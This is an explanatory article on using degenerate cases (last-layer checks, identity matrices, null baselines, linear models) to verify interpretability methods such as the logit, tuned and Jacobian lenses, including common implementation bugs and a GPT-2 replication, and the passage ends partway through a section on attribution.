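# Degenerate cases as tests of interpretability methods

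## Interpretability methods and the cases whose answer is known

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside it, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what they come to represent. Interpretability methods turn these numbers into something a person can read, such as a list of words, a heatmap over a photograph or a diagram of how parts of the network work together.

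A degenerate case is a limiting input, model or setting for which researchers can work out in advance what an interpretability method must return. They need such cases because they seldom have a correct answer to compare against when they study an ordinary trained network.

### The oracle problem

A readable output is weak evidence that a method works. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, which turns a language model's intermediate states into guesses at the next piece of text. Many of the guesses looked sensible. Where the model GPT-2 was about to complete "aut" with "oregressive", an earlier layer gave "oreceptor". In the very first layers, some guesses were simple words of a fitting kind and others were nonsense like "Garland". Someone who sees "Garland" cannot tell whether GPT-2 is in such a state at that point or the code has read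 the wrong vector, and a more sensible guess like "oreceptor" doesn't rule out a coding mistake either.

Heatmaps raise the same difficulty. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite an experiment in which Krishna and colleagues ran six methods for scoring the importance of input features on four tasks. For the same prediction, the median rank correlation between the methods' scores was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which method is right is usually ill-posed, since each method uses its own definition of importance. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted evaluation metrics among the main problems of research on network internals.

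Software engineers have long faced this problem. To test a program, they need an input and a procedure for telling correct output from incorrect output. They call that procedure a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden's work in 1978.

A short program estimates the area under a curve by cutting it into 100 narrow strips, treating each strip as a trapezium and adding them up. The programmer has mistakenly given the two end heights full weight, where the rule gives them half. A user asks for the area under $x^x$ between 0 and 1, which no formula in elementary functions will give. The program returns 0.793, but the right figure is 0.783. The wrong answer looks reasonable because the curve starts at a height of 1, dips to about 0.69 and climbs back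 to 1. The user then tries the constant function 1 over the same interval. The area is a unit square, so the answer must be 1, but the program returns 1.01.

Some easy cases would not have exposed the mistake. For example, the faulty program correctly returns an area of 0 for an interval of zero length, because it multiplies every height by a strip width of zero, whether or not the height is weighted correctly.

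Barr and colleagues use "ground truth" for an oracle that always gives the right answer, and they remark that nobody can know it outside the most trivial cases. The unit square is one such case, and it supplies what they call a partial oracle, which can judge the program on only some inputs. Interpretability has much the same problem. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) point out in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* that most measures of an explanation's faithfulness require true importance scores or synthetic data, neither of which is available in real applications.

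### What the methods take in and return

Many of the methods in question work on the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms every position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, accordingly write the vector after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

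$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP in layer $k$. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The largest GPT-2 model has 48 layers, vectors with 1,600 entries and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

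A lens takes the residual-stream vector at some layer and position and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the model's own final step to the vector, as if that layer were the last. A tuned lens first adjusts the vector, using an adjustment that researchers train separately for each layer to bring the result close to the model's eventual output. A Jacobian lens replaces the trained adjustment with an average of derivatives.

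An attribution method takes a model, an input and usually a baseline, which is a reference input such as an all-black image. It returns one number for each input feature or internal component, meant to measure its contribution to the output. A heatmap displays these numbers over the image. Some methods satisfy completeness, meaning that the numbers add up to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline.

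Patching uses two runs of the same model, such as one on "The capital of France is" and one on "The capital of Italy is". The researcher repeats the first run, replaces one activation (an internal value or vector) with its counterpart from the second, and measures how the output changes. If "Rome" becomes more likely relative to "Paris", that activation carries information that the model uses.

A circuit is a larger-scale claim that a subset of a model's components and connections carries out some behaviour. Search methods take a model and a set of prompts that call for the behaviour, and return a candidate subset. Researchers then usually report the circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit is left intact.

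A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations and labels, such as whether each sentence is positive or negative. The classifier learns to predict the label from the activation, and the researcher reports its accuracy on held-out examples. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that the model's later layers may never use it.

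A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If the dictionary has eight times as many directions as the activation has entries, a 1,600-entry activation becomes a list of 12,800 strengths, nearly all zero. Training balances rebuilding the activation accurately from this list against keeping the number of non-zero strengths small. The SAE returns the strengths and the rebuilt activation. People or other models then work out what each direction stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

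### The four parts of a degenerate case

To state a degenerate case in full one has to give the method, the limiting case, the required answer and the tolerance, which is the deviation one is willing to put down to numerical error. For the logit lens at the last layer, a test takes three lines of schematic code:

```
own  = model_scores(tokens)
lens = unembed(final_rescale(residual[last_layer]))
assert max(abs(own - lens)) < 0.001
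```

The four parts, next to those of the area program, are as follows.

| Part | Area program | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Method | trapezium rule, 100 strips | logit lens |
| Limiting case | the constant function 1, from 0 to 1 | the last layer |
| Required answer | 1 | the model's own scores |
| Tolerance | 0.000000001 | 0.001 |

The lens applies the model's final step to vectors from earlier layers. At the last layer, this is the same operation that produces the model's output, so the lens's scores must match the model's.

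A natural expectation can be wrong, so it is different from a known answer. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to a sentence about two meanings of "plasma" that repeats a phrase word for word, and was surprised that the repeated word appeared only in the very last layers. Copying seems easy, so one might expect the word to appear early. A tester who had required that would have looked for a bug in code that may well have been correct.

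Tolerances depend on how the computer stores numbers. Near a score of 100, neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart in the usual 32-bit format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large language models, they are 0.5 apart, so a correct lens could fail a tolerance of 0.001. Roy notes in *Verification*, an encyclopedia entry on testing engineering simulations, that using more digits reduces round-off errors. Doubtful cases can therefore be settled by rerunning the comparison in higher precision, which shrinks a discrepancy caused by rounding but leaves one caused by reading the wrong layer about the same.

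When a definition supplies no convenient case, a tester can build one. Engineers do this with the method of manufactured solutions. They pick the answer first and then add a term to the equation so that the chosen answer solves it exactly. In Roy's example, the answer is a temperature pattern of sine and cosine waves around 400 kelvin. The program solves the altered equation on grids from 9×9 to 129×129 points, and the error falls with the square of the grid spacing, which is the theoretical rate. The pattern doesn't have to be one that would occur in a real plate. The counterpart in interpretability is a network whose weights the tester writes by hand, so the tester knows which inputs matter and by how much.

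Roy also advises choosing an answer for which none of the derivatives in the equation vanish and no single term dominates the others, and this advice carries over to interpretability methods. The interval of zero length violates it because the wrongly weighted heights drop out of the result.

### Exact checks and null checks

The last-layer lens allows an exact check because the required answer is a definite value. A deviation beyond the tolerance means that either the code or the tester's derivation of the answer is wrong.

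A null check applies a method to a case that contains nothing the method is meant to detect. The best-known example comes from neuroscience, where researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon into an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) names a narrow class of failures after the salmon, in which someone runs a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. For neural networks, the usual null case is a network with random weights.

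A null check provides a baseline for comparison. If an analysis tests 1,000 spots in a brain and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in twenty, about 50 spots will pass even if there is no brain activity and the analysis has no bugs. Finding 50 spots in a living brain is therefore not yet evidence of activity.

A simple statistical correction for the number of tests fixes the salmon researchers' problem. *The Dead Salmons* treats such cases as the easy ones. In the harder ones, an effect is large compared with chance but not unusual compared with what a randomized network produces. For example, a probe can do better than chance on an untrained network, because random layers still pass on information about the input words. The choice of null therefore matters, and the paper lists several besides full randomization, including resetting a single block of layers and using a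 checkpoint from partway through training. Each helps answer a different question about where the effect comes from.

Null checks also help interpret a score that has no natural scale. Spieker and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME, two popular attribution methods, by nudging each input feature and comparing the size of the effect with the feature's importance score. The average rank correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on Californian house prices, and 0.29 and 0.31 on wine ratings. Random importance scores gave about 0, so even the wine results reflect something about the models, though much less than one would want from an explanation.

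### Bugs and overinterpretation

An interpretability result can go wrong in two ways. The code can have an implementation bug, so that it does not compute what the method's definition specifies. Even when the code is correct, researchers can overinterpret its output by making a claim about the model that the output does not support.

*interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer begins by rotating the vector it receives in some arbitrary way. No information is lost and the outputs are identical. The last-layer check must still pass, but in the middle of the network the logit lens would return gibberish, because it multiplies vectors by a matrix that does not fit their coordinates. Somebody who concluded that this model does not predict the next word until the end would be wrong, and debugging would not correct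 the mistake.

Engineers call the two questions verification and validation. Easterbrook, in the blog post *the difference between verification and validation* (2010), recalls a list of definitions drafted for NASA in the 1990s. Verification concerns whether one is building the system right, and validation whether one is building the right system. For numerical work, Roache (1998) describes them as "solving the equations right" and "solving the right equations". For an interpretability method, verification means establishing that the code follows the definition, and validation means establishing that the defined quantity bears on the claim.

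The parallel is imperfect because an engineer can validate a simulation against physical measurements, and no such measurement exists for a claim about what a network "represents". The closest substitute is to intervene on the network and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. *The Dead Salmons* describes the typical failure as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, as when a researcher can decode a concept from the activations and reports that the network computes it.

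Exact checks are mostly for verification, and null checks mostly guard against overinterpretation, though null checks can also catch bugs. If a probe reaches 100% accuracy on test examples labeled by coin toss, those examples were probably in its training data.

In engineering, a completed verification study supports a statement about the code's correctness only under the conditions of that study, according to the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012). The report does not count a common shortcut, comparing two programs with each other, as verification, since often nobody can verify the reference program either and the two may not be solving the same problem. Comparing two attribution libraries has similar problems. They can disagree with no bug in either because one uses a black image as its baseline and the other a blurred one, and they can agree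 because one copied a mistake from the other.

### Benchmarks, robustness tests and ablation studies

Degenerate cases are easy to confuse with related tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a proposal for reviewing claims about circuits, lists three of these tests separately in its checklist: sanity checks against null baselines, robustness on held-out data, and validation through interventions.

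A benchmark scores methods or studies against an answer key that need not follow from any definition. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) uses ten replication tasks from the literature, each with a documented circuit. In one, a model has to produce "CEO" from "Chief Executive Officer". Earlier researchers found these circuits with interpretability methods, so the answer key lacks any component they missed.

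*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a borderline case, tested whether attribution methods could reveal defects planted in image classifiers, such as a background that correlated with the label. The methods identified the spurious background but could not conclusively distinguish mislabelled training examples from normal ones. The test resembles a degenerate case because the defect was known in advance. However, training determined how heavily the classifier relied on the background, so knowing the defect was not enough to determine the exact correct heatmap. Another planted defect, re-initialized weights, comes closer to a proper null check.

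Robustness tests change the input slightly and measure how much the explanation changes. Someone then has to decide how much change is too much, because the model's own computation may have changed as well. Spieker and colleagues faced this problem when they slightly perturbed features that SHAP or LIME had rated as nearly irrelevant. Between 26% and 33% of these features still noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation. The researchers do not conclude that the explainers are at fault, because every feature may matter somewhat, or a low-ranked feature may act through its interaction with others.

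A borderline case is a change to the input that has no effect on the model's output. Barez and colleagues mention attribution methods that respond to such changes. For example, let $f(x) = 2x$, with input 3 and output 6. If every input is recorded one unit higher and the model is adjusted to correct for this, it becomes $g(x) = 2x - 2$, with input 4 and output 6. The gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to the input, is 2 in both versions, but a common attribution method multiplies the gradient by the input, so its result goes from 6 to 8. Code that returns 8 has no bug, because 8 follows from the method's definition. A critic who thinks importance should not depend on where the scale starts can reasonably object to the definition.

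An ablation study removes a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measures what the model loses. The result is hard to predict by intuition. *The Dead Salmons* describes cases in which removal changes nothing because other pathways compensate. Ablation is an exact check when the component's output weights are all zero, because removing it must leave every score unchanged, and any change points to a bug in the ablation code. Removing a random set of components, as large as the circuit under study, is only close to a null check, because randomly chosen parts of a trained network also contribute to its output.

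## Lenses at the final layer and with the identity map

Lenses have some of the simplest exact checks in interpretability. One is the last-layer check from the previous section. Another applies to lenses that multiply the residual-stream vector by a matrix. When that matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged, the lens must give the same output as the plain logit lens.

### The formulas of the three lenses

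Let $h_L$ be the last residual-stream vector, "norm" the model's final rescaling and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. One can split the running sum $h_L$ at any earlier layer $\ell$ into the vector so far and the updates still to come:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L) = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k + m_k)\Big)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as what remains when one sets those later updates to zero:

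$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

This shortcut works reasonably well for GPT-2 and badly for some other models. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, in more than half of the layers, the top guess was often just the input token. The tuned lens is their remedy. It multiplies the vector by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a vector $b_\ell$ before the final step:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

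Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is newer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic. It uses a Jacobian, which is a table of derivatives. If raising the second entry of $h_\ell$ by 0.001 raises the fifth entry of the final vector by 0.002, the Jacobian has a 2 in row 5, column 2. The lens averages such tables over many texts and positions:

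$$\text{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the small change, and $t'$ is the position where one measures its effect. Later positions count because attention carries information forward. The average runs over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens and yields one square matrix per layer.

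Barez and colleagues note that the logit lens and the tuned lens mainly estimate the next token, while the J-lens describes how the current vector influences the output in general. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about an old painting after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top J-lens reading across a range of layers was "orange".

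### The last layer

When $\ell = L$, the sum in the formula for the scores has no terms, so the logit lens equals the model's output. The J-lens differs only in applying a matrix, so it also returns the model's scores if $J_L$ is the identity. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which compares ways of training models with planted quirks, notes that the two lenses are identical at the last layer by construction. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, leaves the last layer out of its analysis for the same reason.

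Gurnee and colleagues found that all three lenses converge in the final few layers, with nearly identical top predictions. At the last layer, the logit lens and the J-lens agree because of their formulas, so their agreement there is not evidence about the model. How many layers earlier the agreement begins has to be measured.

The test is less strict for the tuned lens, because $A_L$ and $b_L$ are learned. At the last layer, the identity matrix and a zero vector give a KL divergence of exactly zero, the minimum, so a trained lens should come close to the model's scores there. A stricter test is possible before the first training step. Belrose and colleagues start every $A_\ell$ at the identity and every $b_\ell$ at zero, so at that point the tuned lens must match the logit lens at every layer, up to rounding.

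Small changes to a method can change the layer at which the degenerate case occurs. Belrose and colleagues also discuss an extended logit lens that keeps the model's last layer and skips only the layers between it and $\ell$. When applied to $h_{L-1}$, this lens skips nothing, so it must reproduce the model's output. If a tester fed it $h_L$ instead, the last layer would run twice and a correct implementation would fail the test.

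### Normalizing twice

The last-layer check is good at exposing a bug in which code applies the final rescaling to a vector that has already gone through it. In this rescaling, many current models divide the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and then multiply each entry by a learned number called its gain.

For the vector $h = (1, 1)$ with gains of 1 and 3, the root mean square is 1, so the correct result is $(1, 3)$, a ratio of 1:3. Normalizing again divides $(1, 3)$ by its root mean square, $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, which gives $(0.45, 1.34)$. Multiplying by the gains then gives $(0.45, 4.02)$, a ratio of 1:9.

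This can change the lens's top guess. Suppose the score of "red" is five times the first entry and the score of "blue" is the second entry. Normalizing once gives 5 for "red" and 3 for "blue". Normalizing twice gives about 2.2 and 4.0, so "blue" becomes the top guess.

The error occurs only because the gains are unequal. With gains of 3 and 3, the vector would be $(3, 3)$ after either one pass or two. New networks usually start with all gains equal to 1, so a tester who runs the check on a small untrained model will not find this bug. The plots in *interpreting GPT* use vectors taken after the division but before the learned step, and normalizing those again also causes no error.

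Lens code can easily normalize the last layer's output twice, because Hugging Face's transformers library, where researchers often get their vectors, returns that output already normalized. *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, from an older version of the library, shows that the program saves the current vector before each layer, then applies the final normalization after the last layer and saves the result. For a 12-layer GPT-2, the list therefore holds 13 vectors per position: the initial vector, the raw outputs of layers 1 to 11, and the normalized output of layer 12.

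Hugging Face's current documentation, *Model outputs*, warns that some models normalize the last hidden state or otherwise process it before returning it. Further down, the page describes the list simply as the hidden states at the output of each layer. A programmer who reads only that description and normalizes every vector on the list will get 12 correct readings and one wrong one.

This bug affects only the last layer, so a failed check there does not necessarily cast doubt on the readings from other layers. Removing the normalization from the whole lens would let the last-layer check pass but make the other 12 readings wrong. A safer repair is to capture the raw output of the last layer and treat it like the others.

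A Hugging Face forum user decoded the vectors of every layer in a Llama 3.2 model and expected the last layer to reproduce the generated text. Every token matched except the first, which came out as the same Chinese character whatever the question was.

The posted code suggests why. For the first generated token, the library returns vectors for all prompt positions, and the code decodes the one at the first position, which comes before the question and so cannot depend on it. For each later token, the library returns only one vector, so the same line of code picks the right one.

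The code subtracts the vector's mean, which Llama's normalization does not do, but it still gets the later top tokens right. Comparing only the top tokens is therefore a weak check. Comparing all the scores would also have exposed the wrong normalization.

Library updates can also break code that used to pass. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that since version 4.54 of the transformers library, the layers of Qwen and Llama models return a bare array instead of a tuple containing one. Code that takes the first item of the output used to get the vectors for all prompts and now gets only those for the first prompt, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. A last-layer check on a single prompt can pass anyway, so the check should be run on two different prompts at once. Dumas's library, which gives many models a common interface, runs automatic tests whenever it loads a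 model, and these detected the change on the first day.

### Replacing the Jacobian with the identity

If $J_\ell$ is the identity, then $J_\ell h_\ell = h_\ell$, and the J-lens formula becomes the logit lens formula. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses lenses to look for backdoors in fine-tuned models, therefore treats the logit lens as a special case of the J-lens. A tester can check this equivalence at any layer and on any vector, including a random one, without computing a Jacobian.

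A pass means that both lenses share the same final step, including the normalization, the unembedding and any adjustment the model makes to its scores. The test can't check the Jacobian, because it replaces the Jacobian with the identity. It also misses some errors in how the code uses the matrix. Code that transposes the matrix will pass, because the identity is its own transpose. Code that multiplies by the matrix after normalizing, instead of before as the definition requires, will also pass.

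This case is too easy to reveal these faults, as the interval of zero length was in the area program. A slightly harder case uses a matrix that moves each entry down one place and the last entry to the top. It turns $(1, 2, 3)$ into $(3, 1, 2)$, and the J-lens must return whatever the logit lens returns for the shifted vector. If the code swapped rows and columns, it would produce $(2, 3, 1)$. If it shifted the entries after normalizing, they would carry the wrong gains. The check would catch both faults, provided the gains differ from one another.

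### The Jacobian at its target layer

The target layer is the layer whose output the Jacobian differentiates. At that layer, the starting and target vectors at each position are the same, so the derivative of one with respect to the other is the identity. The derivative with respect to the vector at any other position is zero, because no attention step remains to carry a change between positions. The value of $J$ at the target layer therefore depends on how the average treats these zeros.

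Gurnee and colleagues' pseudocode sums the derivatives over all target positions $t'$ and then averages over the starting positions $t$. For each starting position, one derivative is the identity matrix and the rest are zero, so each sum is the identity and so is the average.

Their printed formula can also mean a plain average over all pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$. The public reimplementation *JLence*, which ran the method on four Qwen and Gemma models, takes it that way. A text with $S$ positions has $S(S+1)/2$ such pairs. In $S$ of them the two positions coincide and the derivative is the identity, and in all others it is zero. The average is

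$$J_{\text{target}} = \frac{S}{S(S+1)/2}\,I = \frac{2}{S+1}\,I$$

With three tokens there are six pairs, three of which contribute an identity, so the average is half the identity.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, average over strictly later positions, so every term at the target layer is zero.

| Averaging rule | Target-layer diagonal, $S = 3$ | Target-layer diagonal, $S = 128$ |
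|---|---|---|
| Sum over $t'$, then average over $t$ | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all pairs $t' \ge t$ | 0.5 | 0.0155 |
| Later positions only | 0 | 0 |

A tester has to know which rule the code follows to know the correct answer. *JLence* predicts $2/(S+1)$ and reports exactly that value. A tester who expected the identity instead would report a bug in correct code.

The factor has no noticeable effect on the words the lens returns, because normalization divides a vector by its own size. It maps $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1, 1)$ to the same result, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In *JLence*, the J-lens agrees with the model's top guess every time at the final layer, even though its matrix there is a small fraction of the identity. Checking the readout alone therefore can't distinguish the two rules at that layer. If all texts have the same length, it can't distinguish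 them at any layer, because both rules add up the same derivatives and divide by different counts.

The factor does matter for some interventions. Gurnee and colleagues steer a model by adding a multiple of a J-lens vector (a row of $W_U J_\ell$) to the residual stream. With 128-token texts, the same multiplier would add a vector 64.5 times shorter under pair averaging, unless the code first rescales the vectors to a fixed length. The factor cancels in their procedure for swapping one concept for another. Anyone testing $J$ at the target layer should therefore check the matrix itself.

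By default, Gurnee and colleagues use the second-to-last layer as the target, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings. $J$ is then the identity at the second-to-last layer, so the J-lens there must equal the logit lens at the same layer, but need not equal the model's output.

### Four checks and a step-size problem

*JLence* includes four validation checks, which its developer ran on Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B parameters) and Gemma-2 (2B and 9B).

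| Check | Required answer | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on the raw last-layer vector | the model's own scores | 0.0 |
| J-lens with the identity as its matrix | the logit lens | 0.0 |
| $J$ at the last layer | $2/(S+1)$ on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | none |
| $J$ times a direction | the change measured by nudging the network | 0.5–2.1% |

The check against the model's scores also tests whether the lens includes steps specific to the model. Gemma-2 has an unusual rule for applying its gains and squeezes its final scores into a range between −30 and 30. A lens that left out either step would fail the check.

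The comparison with a nudged network is a finite-difference check, and it is the only one of the four checks that tests the derivatives between layers. The tester picks a direction $v$ and a small step $\varepsilon$, runs the network with $\varepsilon v$ added to the vector at layer $\ell$, and runs it again with $\varepsilon v$ subtracted. The difference between the results, divided by $2\varepsilon$, should be close to $J_\ell v$. The check is valuable because it doesn't rely on the software that computes derivatives. On Apple's graphics hardware, which *JLence* uses, that software has a known fault that can silently return an all-zero Jacobian.

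The step size is difficult to choose. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the disagreement rose from about 0.5% with a step of 0.1 to 7% with a step of 0.01 and 33% with a step of 0.001, although a smaller step should approximate a derivative more closely. *JLence* attributes the errors to rounding.

An invented example gives errors of a similar size. Suppose the measured quantity is near 10,000 and rises by 1 for each unit of the nudge. In 32-bit format, neighbouring values near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart. A step of 0.1 each way produces a difference of 0.2, which rounding can distort by about 0.5%. The distortion can reach 5% with a step of 0.01, and 50% with a step of 0.001. Larger models have larger activations, so they need larger steps. But if the step is too large, the network's response stops being a straight line, which also makes the estimate wrong.

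A single failed finite-difference check is therefore hard to interpret. Repeating it with several step sizes helps, because rounding error shrinks as the step grows, while a wrong derivative leaves a gap at every step size. Switching to 64-bit numbers also helps. A check with a 2% tolerance would miss a fault that changes the Jacobian by 1%.

The check also has a more basic limit. The code usually applies the nudge and takes the derivative at the same place in the network, so if that place is one layer off, the two still agree perfectly and the check misses the error.

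The lens may not be useful even if its Jacobian is fully correct. A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies the entire vector by an average of derivatives from other texts. Ostrow and colleagues point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians being averaged. Whether the lens is useful is a question of validation, in the previous section's terms, and the four checks cover only verification.

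### Four mistakes without symptoms

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* is a collection of Jacobian lenses for 24 training checkpoints of an open language model. Its developer made four mistakes while building it, and each time the code returned plausible numbers.

The code read the vector entering a layer, whereas the reference implementation reads the vector leaving it. It used the last layer as the target, but the reference uses the second-to-last. It included the final position of each text as a starting position, which pulls the average towards the identity because that position has no later positions to influence. It also pooled all positions from all texts into one average, which gives long texts more weight. The reference averages within each text first and then across texts.

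The developer found these mistakes only by comparing the results with a published lens for another model, Qwen3.5-4B. After the corrections, the two lenses had a cosine similarity of 0.9984, where 1 means the same direction. Reading from the wrong side of the layer had given 0.96, which is easy to mistake for noise, since two lenses for the same Olmo checkpoint, computed from separate sets of 25 texts, had a similarity of 0.987. High similarities are easy to get here because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so even an untrained model's Jacobians somewhat resemble a trained model's.

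The Olmo code also passes the check that $J$ is the identity at the target layer, with a value of 1.00000. We can deduce from the definitions which of the four mistakes this check would have caught, though this is not an experimental result from the developer.

| Mistake | $J$ at the code's target layer | Check fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the vector that enters the layer | identity plus the derivative of one layer | yes |
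| Last layer as target | identity | no |
| Final position included | identity | no |
| Pooled average | identity | no |

If the code reads the starting vector from the wrong side but the target from the correct side, one whole layer separates them, so the result is no longer the identity. If it reads both vectors from the wrong side, they coincide again and the check passes.

The wrong target passes because $J$ is the identity at whatever layer the code treats as its target. It would fail only if the tester wrote the reference's layer number into the check. The other two mistakes change which positions enter the average and how much each one counts, but they pass because every position contributes the same identity matrix at the target layer, so the average stays the same. Under pair averaging, the check would detect the extra position. For a text of five tokens, the diagonal should be 5/15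 if all positions serve as starting points and 4/14 if the final one does not.

To catch the other three mistakes, a tester needs a case in which positions differ. One example is a hand-built network whose first layer adds to each vector the average of all vectors up to and including that position, tested on one text of two tokens and one of three. In the two-token text, a unit change at the first position changes the first output by 2 and the second by 1/2, for a total of 2.5. In the three-token text, the totals for the first two positions are 2.83 and 1.83, which average 2.33.

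Under the reference's rules for the final position and the averaging, $J$ must be 2.417 times the identity, where 2.417 is the mean of 2.5 and 2.33. This small example ignores the reference's rule of skipping the first four positions. Including the final positions would give a factor of exactly 2, and pooling would give 2.389. If a second layer doubles every vector, placing the target after it by mistake would give 4.833.

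Three of the four mistakes are errors only relative to the reference implementation. The target, positions and averaging rule are choices within the method, and Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants with fairly similar results. A lens that targets the last layer is a legitimate Jacobian lens. Such a difference becomes a fault when someone compares the lens's numbers with those of a lens fitted by other rules, and the natural test is then to compare the code's output with that of the reference code. *Silent Dissent* reports this test for its rewritten fitting code, which matched the original to within 0.00000001 on the same model.

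### A replication on GPT-2

One replication, which applied the J-lens to GPT-2 small (12 layers, 124 million parameters), shows that exact checks can leave much unresolved. When the identity replaced the Jacobian, its J-lens matched the logit lens bit for bit. A finite-difference check in 64-bit arithmetic gave a relative error of at most 8.4 × 10⁻⁷.

The J-lens then did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The test used 60 new prompts and measured how high each lens ranked the model's top choice for the next token. In the early layers the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd throughout. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers. Computing the Jacobians from 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the J-lens's average rank in the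 early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

The two checks covered the final step and the derivatives. They did not cover the four places where the Olmo code had gone wrong: which side of the layer the code reads from, the target layer, the choice of positions and the averaging rule. This is not evidence that the GPT-2 code has such a mistake, but the checks cannot rule one out. The strong effect of the skipped positions shows that at least one of these choices matters a good deal on GPT-2.

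Something other than a bug could also explain the result. Gurnee and colleagues did not design the J-lens to predict the model's next token, and they found that it was the worst of the three lenses at doing so, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The logit lens also does well on GPT-2.

The J-lens also did worse on the replication's other test, which measured how well each lens predicted the tokens one to five places further on. That result is harder to explain this way, because *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, attributes most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens to such later tokens.

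The J-lens does better in reproductions on larger models. The review reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the J-lens did better on the 7-billion-parameter version. At layer 19 of the larger model, the J-lens's top prediction matched the model's in 10.7% of cases, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens.

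*JLence* also used a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the J-lens put "Paris" first at layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did.

These results are consistent with the J-lens needing a larger model, but they do not establish it. The models differ in family and training as well as size, and *JLence* averages over different pairs of positions than the reference does. A more direct test would run Anthropic's published code on GPT-2 small and compare its matrices with the replication's, using the same texts. If the matrices agree, the poor result comes from the method on that model, not from the replication. If they differ, the layer where they first diverge would be a good place to start looking for the cause.

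## Attribution on linear models

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It is a neural network with a single layer and no nonlinear steps, and its weights describe it completely. An attribution method scores each input's contribution to an output. Such a method is easy to run on a linear model, but researchers disagree about what scores it should give.

### The argument from the linear limit

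Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, used linear models to criticise several popular methods. Their argument has four premises:

1. A linear model is a simple neural network.
2. A method for explaining neural networks should give the correct explanation of a linear model.
3. The correct explanation shows the part of the input that carries the information the model extracts.
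4. DeConvNet, Guided BackProp and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do not show this part.

They conclude that it is a cause for concern when people use these methods on networks with millions of parameters.

A linear model is a neural network by definition. Whether an attribution method must work on linear models depends on what its developers claim. If they claim it works for neural networks in general, one failure on a linear model is enough to refute them. They could limit the claim to deep networks, but then they would need to explain why the method starts to work as layers are added.

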